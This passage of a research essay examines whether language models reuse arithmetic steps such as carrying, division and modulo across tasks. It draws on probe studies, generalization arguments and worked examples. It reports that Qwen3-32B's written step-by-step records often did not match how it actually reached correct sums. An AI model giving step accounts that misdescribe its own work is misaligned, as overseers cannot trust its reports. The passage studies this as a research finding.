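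The auxiliary training extended the range a little, but Llama-3.2-1B still failed almost completely on numbers three digits longer than those it had trained on.

The gap between decoding and accuracy is less surprising given what the probe measured. The researchers fitted and tested it on numbers below 1,000, so we do not know whether (a + b) mod 10 was still decodable at 18 digits. This last digit is also the only digit of a sum that never depends on a carry. For (a + b) mod 100, which does depend on one, the probe reached only 9.6%. The researchers acknowledge that their probes do not fully distinguish between a failure to represent long numbers properly and a failure to apply addition to them reliably. Digit alignment succeeds without instructions for carrying, which suggests that finding the right columns is a large part of the difficulty. The auxiliary tasks used by Cai and colleagues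 may also have taught models to find them.

Another experiment in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* uses integer division and modulo directly. The prompt gives a rule for adding two numbers column by column. At each step, the model must add the last digits and the carry to get a total T, write T mod 10 as the next digit of the answer, carry T // 10, and remove the last digits. It must record every step and then state the sum.

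Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it followed the procedure in the prompt correctly in only 24 of those 90 cases. Across sums of all lengths, it removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Its carry was right in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as a constant guess, and its answer digit was right in 14.2%. For 55900 + 40560, its recorded steps lead to 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460. The model must have found most of its sums in some other way, so right answers were poor evidence that it was using the procedure.

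These results show that "procedure" is ambiguous in the step from premise 4 (the model uses one procedure for both tasks) to premise 5 (it succeeds on unseen tasks). If the word means a rule that holds for numbers of any size, premise 5 is fairly safe for tasks that need only this rule, but experiments on a limited range of numbers cannot establish premise 4. If it means whatever the model does on the problems tested, experiments can establish premise 4, but premise 5 no longer follows. For example, a model might use one procedure for both tasks on dividends below 1,000 and fail on both above that. Tests on larger numbers can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it, because they also cover a limited range.

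### When reuse helps and when it hurts

Reusing a step should help if the step is correct over the whole range of the new task. Suppose a model can find the quotient for any dividend below 1,000 and starts learning to convert hours into days and hours. For 700 hours, it can reuse 700 // 24 = 29 and only has to learn to subtract 29 × 24 = 696, which leaves 4 hours. It should need few examples, much as the networks that had learned n + 1 needed few examples of n − 1. If its quotients were reliable only for dividends below 100, it could convert 47 hours correctly but fail on 700.

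The model also has to get the other steps right, as Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes with months show.

Reusing a learned step should hurt accuracy if the step gives wrong results on the new task. Suppose a model has learned modulo only for the divisors 2, 5 and 10. It can then ignore everything except the last digit: 47 mod 5 is the same as 7 mod 5, which is 2. If it reuses this step for 47 mod 9, it will answer 7 instead of 2. For mod 9, the step gives the right remainder for only 10 of the 90 two-digit dividends (90 to 99), which is no better than guessing. The hidden states for mod 5 and mod 9 might look very similar in such a model because it wrongly uses the same step for both.

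Further training can correct a harmful step if the weights are free to change. Furuta and colleagues froze them in their experiments, which may be why borrowed parts sometimes prevented learning altogether. A partly correct step might be harder to get rid of. With a divisor of 4, for example, the last-digit rule works whenever the tens digit is even. It gives a remainder of 3 for both 47 and 57, but the correct remainder for 57 is 1.
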